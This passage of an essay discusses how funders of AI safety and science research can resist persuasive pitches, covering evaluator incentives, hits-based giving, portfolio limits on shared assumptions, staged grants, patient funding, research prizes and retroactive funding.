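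Even so, a funder can judge an evaluator better than it can judge an applicant. The evaluator ranks dozens of projects, explains many of the choices and may return every three months, while most applicants appear once. The evaluator's fee is the same whichever project gets the money, so it doesn't reward overselling any one of them. But results take years, and until then the funder will mostly be judging how well the evaluator argues.

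A funder could reduce the problem by paying evaluators a fixed sum for each round and setting their budgets a year in advance. It could also read two evaluators' notes on the same project without knowing who wrote which.

Evaluators face social as well as financial pressure. Mowshowitz says rich people who start giving their money away may lose the ability to have normal friendships and conversations, and he worries that the new platform could do the same to evaluators. He hasn't seen this happen at SFF, but if applicants know which seven people will divide the money, they have a strong reason to befriend them.

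### When most grants are supposed to fail

Funders often accept a high failure rate on purpose. In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was willing to support projects with more than a 90% chance of failing if success would be valuable enough. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries.

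Suppose a $100,000 grant has a 1% chance of producing research worth $30 million and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is $300,000, three times its cost. A cautious grant that always produces $150,000 of value is worth half as much. A funder who makes 100 of the risky grants spends $10 million and expects $30 million of value, although about 99 of the projects will fail.

Such rare successes make it even harder to judge a funder by results. Suppose another funder has poorer judgment, so each of its grants has only a 0.5% chance of success. We would need about 4,700 grants from each funder to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by counting successes, at the usual 5% significance level.

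This makes hits-based giving attractive to someone with a good pitch and a weak project. The applicant can promise an enormous benefit, admit that success is unlikely, and point out that the failure of similar projects proves nothing. Nobody can tell whether the project has a 1% or a 0.001% chance of saving the world, and that difference determines whether the grant is worth making.

Karnofsky acknowledged some of this danger. He wrote that the funder could not always fully justify its choices in writing, and would not put extreme weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles. He also accepted some risk of being overconfident and underinformed, not just seeming so. He proposed giving decisions to people who had studied the subject deeply and understood the objections. That is reasonable, but outsiders have little way to check whether those people chose a project for its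 merit or because it was pitched well.

Funders can still check the steps that come before a great success. They can ask each applicant what should be true after one year if the project is on track, have evaluators estimate the chance of each step, and compare those forecasts with what happens across all the grants. If an evaluator gives each of 30 steps a 60% chance, about 18 should happen. This comparison will expose an evaluator who believes every applicant's timetable, though it won't prove that an evaluator can spot a breakthrough.

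### Reserved shares and shared assumptions

A *portfolio rule* applies to the whole set of grants, such as a share reserved for newcomers or risky projects. If a funder with 60 grants reserves ten for people it has never funded, those applicants compete only with each other, so being less famous than an established laboratory no longer counts against them. An applicant can still win by being more charming than the other newcomers.

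Funders can easily check whether someone has had a grant before, but it's harder to tell whether a project is risky, and applicants will soon learn to describe ordinary work as daring. It would be better to have evaluators decide which projects are risky and ask them what they expect to fail. A reserve also loses value if the funder fills it every year regardless of quality. If a funder reserves ten grants for newcomers but only six newcomers have projects worth funding, the other four grants should go elsewhere.

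Another portfolio rule limits how much money depends on the same assumption. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants, each with a 10% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 12%. Suppose instead that they can succeed only if one claim about future AI systems is true. The claim has a 20% chance of being true, and if it is, each project has a 50% chance of success. Each grant still has a 10% chance of success, and the funder still expects two successes, but the chance that all of them fail is now about 80%.

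For many causes this would hardly matter, since the average result is the same. In alignment, having at least one workable approach may matter far more than having a fourth. A limit also restricts the damage from a persuasive theory, because no theory can receive the whole budget, however many evaluators favor it. The funder should ask evaluators to name the assumption each project most depends on, since two projects with different methods may rely on the same one.

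A fall in the value of AI companies could hurt many safety funders at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Austin Chen suspects that several large safety funders have much of their wealth tied to AI, and he asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance at 10% or somewhat more, based partly on Claude's estimate. Another comment was that safety funding might then be less valuable. But a researcher halfway through a five-year project would still need to be paid, so funders who promise long grants should set the money aside.

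### Small first grants and early checks

In *staged funding*, a funder makes a small first grant and gives more only if the early work is good. This should reduce the influence of a persuasive pitch, because the funder can base the second decision on the early work instead of promises.

ARPA-E adjusts funding during projects more than most science funders do. Its programme directors agree technical milestones with each team, review progress every quarter, and can change the budget or stop the project early. In *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney describe this as a way to manage risk after choosing projects as well as while choosing them. The agency can afford to back an uncertain battery design because it can stop paying if tests show that the battery won't hold its charge.

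How much staging saves depends on how accurately the funder can judge projects after the first stage. Suppose ten projects would cost £200,000 each, and each has a 10% chance of being valuable. The funder can fund all ten in full at the start, or give each one £50,000 and then decide which should get the remaining £150,000.

| Approach | Valuable projects that pass | Other projects that pass | Total cost | Cost per valuable project |
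|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grants at once | 100% | 100% | £2.00m | £2.00m |
| Accurate early check | 80% | 20% | £0.89m | £1.11m |
| Weak early check | 50% | 40% | £1.12m | £2.23m |

With the accurate check, the funder pays little more than half as much per valuable project as it would with no check. With the weak check, it pays more than with no check, because it stops half the valuable projects after paying for their first stage. Research that is slow to show results often belongs in the last row. For example, work toward a good theory of deception may have produced only three failed definitions after six months, when a shallow project already has an attractive graph.

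The second decision can also let the pitch influence funding again. Laude Moonshots, an American programme that the NSF partly funds, gives eight teams $250,000 and six months to develop their projects. After a Demo Day, they compete for $10 million over several years. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares this to running science like a startup accelerator. Bak-Coleman has long criticised the movement behind such reforms and also objects to the programme's industry-friendly topics, but he has a point about the format. A presentation may decide far more when the prize is 40 times the initial $250,000. Given how accelerators responded to lively founders, the judges would do better to read the results before seeing them presented.

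The strongest evidence for patient funding comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly distinguished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute funded people for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient about early failure. If it didn't renew an appointment, it kept paying for a while so that the investigator could wind down their work. NIH grants were usually shorter and tied to a specific plan.

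Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the institute's support led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The supported scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. We would expect more successes and more failures if patient funding encourages people to take risks.

The scientists weren't chosen at random, however, and the institute may have picked people who were about to do their best work. It also gave them more money and prestige. Prestige probably doesn't explain much, since Azoulay's later study with Stuart and Wang found that the appointment had only a small effect on citations to papers already in print, but the money could explain more. These were also outstanding scientists with long records, so the result only weakly supports giving five years of freedom to an applicant whose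 main evidence is that they did well in a conversation.

A funder can pay in stages and still be patient if the review at each stage suits the work. For a jailbreak defence, the funder and the researcher can agree before the first payment what test the defence has to pass after six months. For a theory, a first grant of two years might be more sensible. When that grant ends, a reviewer who didn't choose the project could ask whether the researcher has ruled anything out, reported failures honestly and changed course for good reasons. These signs of progress are easier to recognise than a breakthrough, and an applicant can't supply them in advance.

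Staging also needs quick decisions. An SFF round takes six to eight months, so a researcher with a six-month first grant could wait longer for the next decision than the grant lasted. Lightcone Commons plans to decide every three months and eventually every month, which would suit small first grants much better.

### Prizes and paying afterwards

A funder can avoid judging promises by paying only for results. Alignment funders have tried this with prizes. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 smaller ones, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, but the judges could test each idea by trying to describe a case in which it would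 fail, and a grand vision did little to help an idea that failed this test.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, was for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could measure this directly, which left applicants even less room for persuasion. They awarded 11 third prizes and no first or second prizes. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the 11 tasks on a larger model and found that only four still showed the pattern. On six, performance fell as models grew and then recovered. The entrants had met the prize's criterion with results that anyone could check in 2022, but those results were a weaker guide to later models than they had seemed.

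Prizes favour people who can afford to work without pay. If a project takes three months and has a 15% chance of winning $20,000, the expected payment is $3,000, or $1,000 a month. A student with a stipend might enter for the experience, but a researcher with rent to pay probably won't. Prizes therefore work better for problems that many people can attempt in a few evenings than for projects that need a laboratory or a year of full-time work.

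*Retroactive funding* pays for work that has already proved useful, without announcing the problem in advance. An investor or grantmaker can cover the early costs in the hope of getting the money back, as grantors do on Lightcone Commons. The later funder can examine finished work, so the original pitch should matter less. But someone still has to decide which work was useful, and the people who did it will want to persuade them. A funder who decides after a year may value a popular paper above an important one, but few researchers will be able to borrow against a reward that is ten years away.
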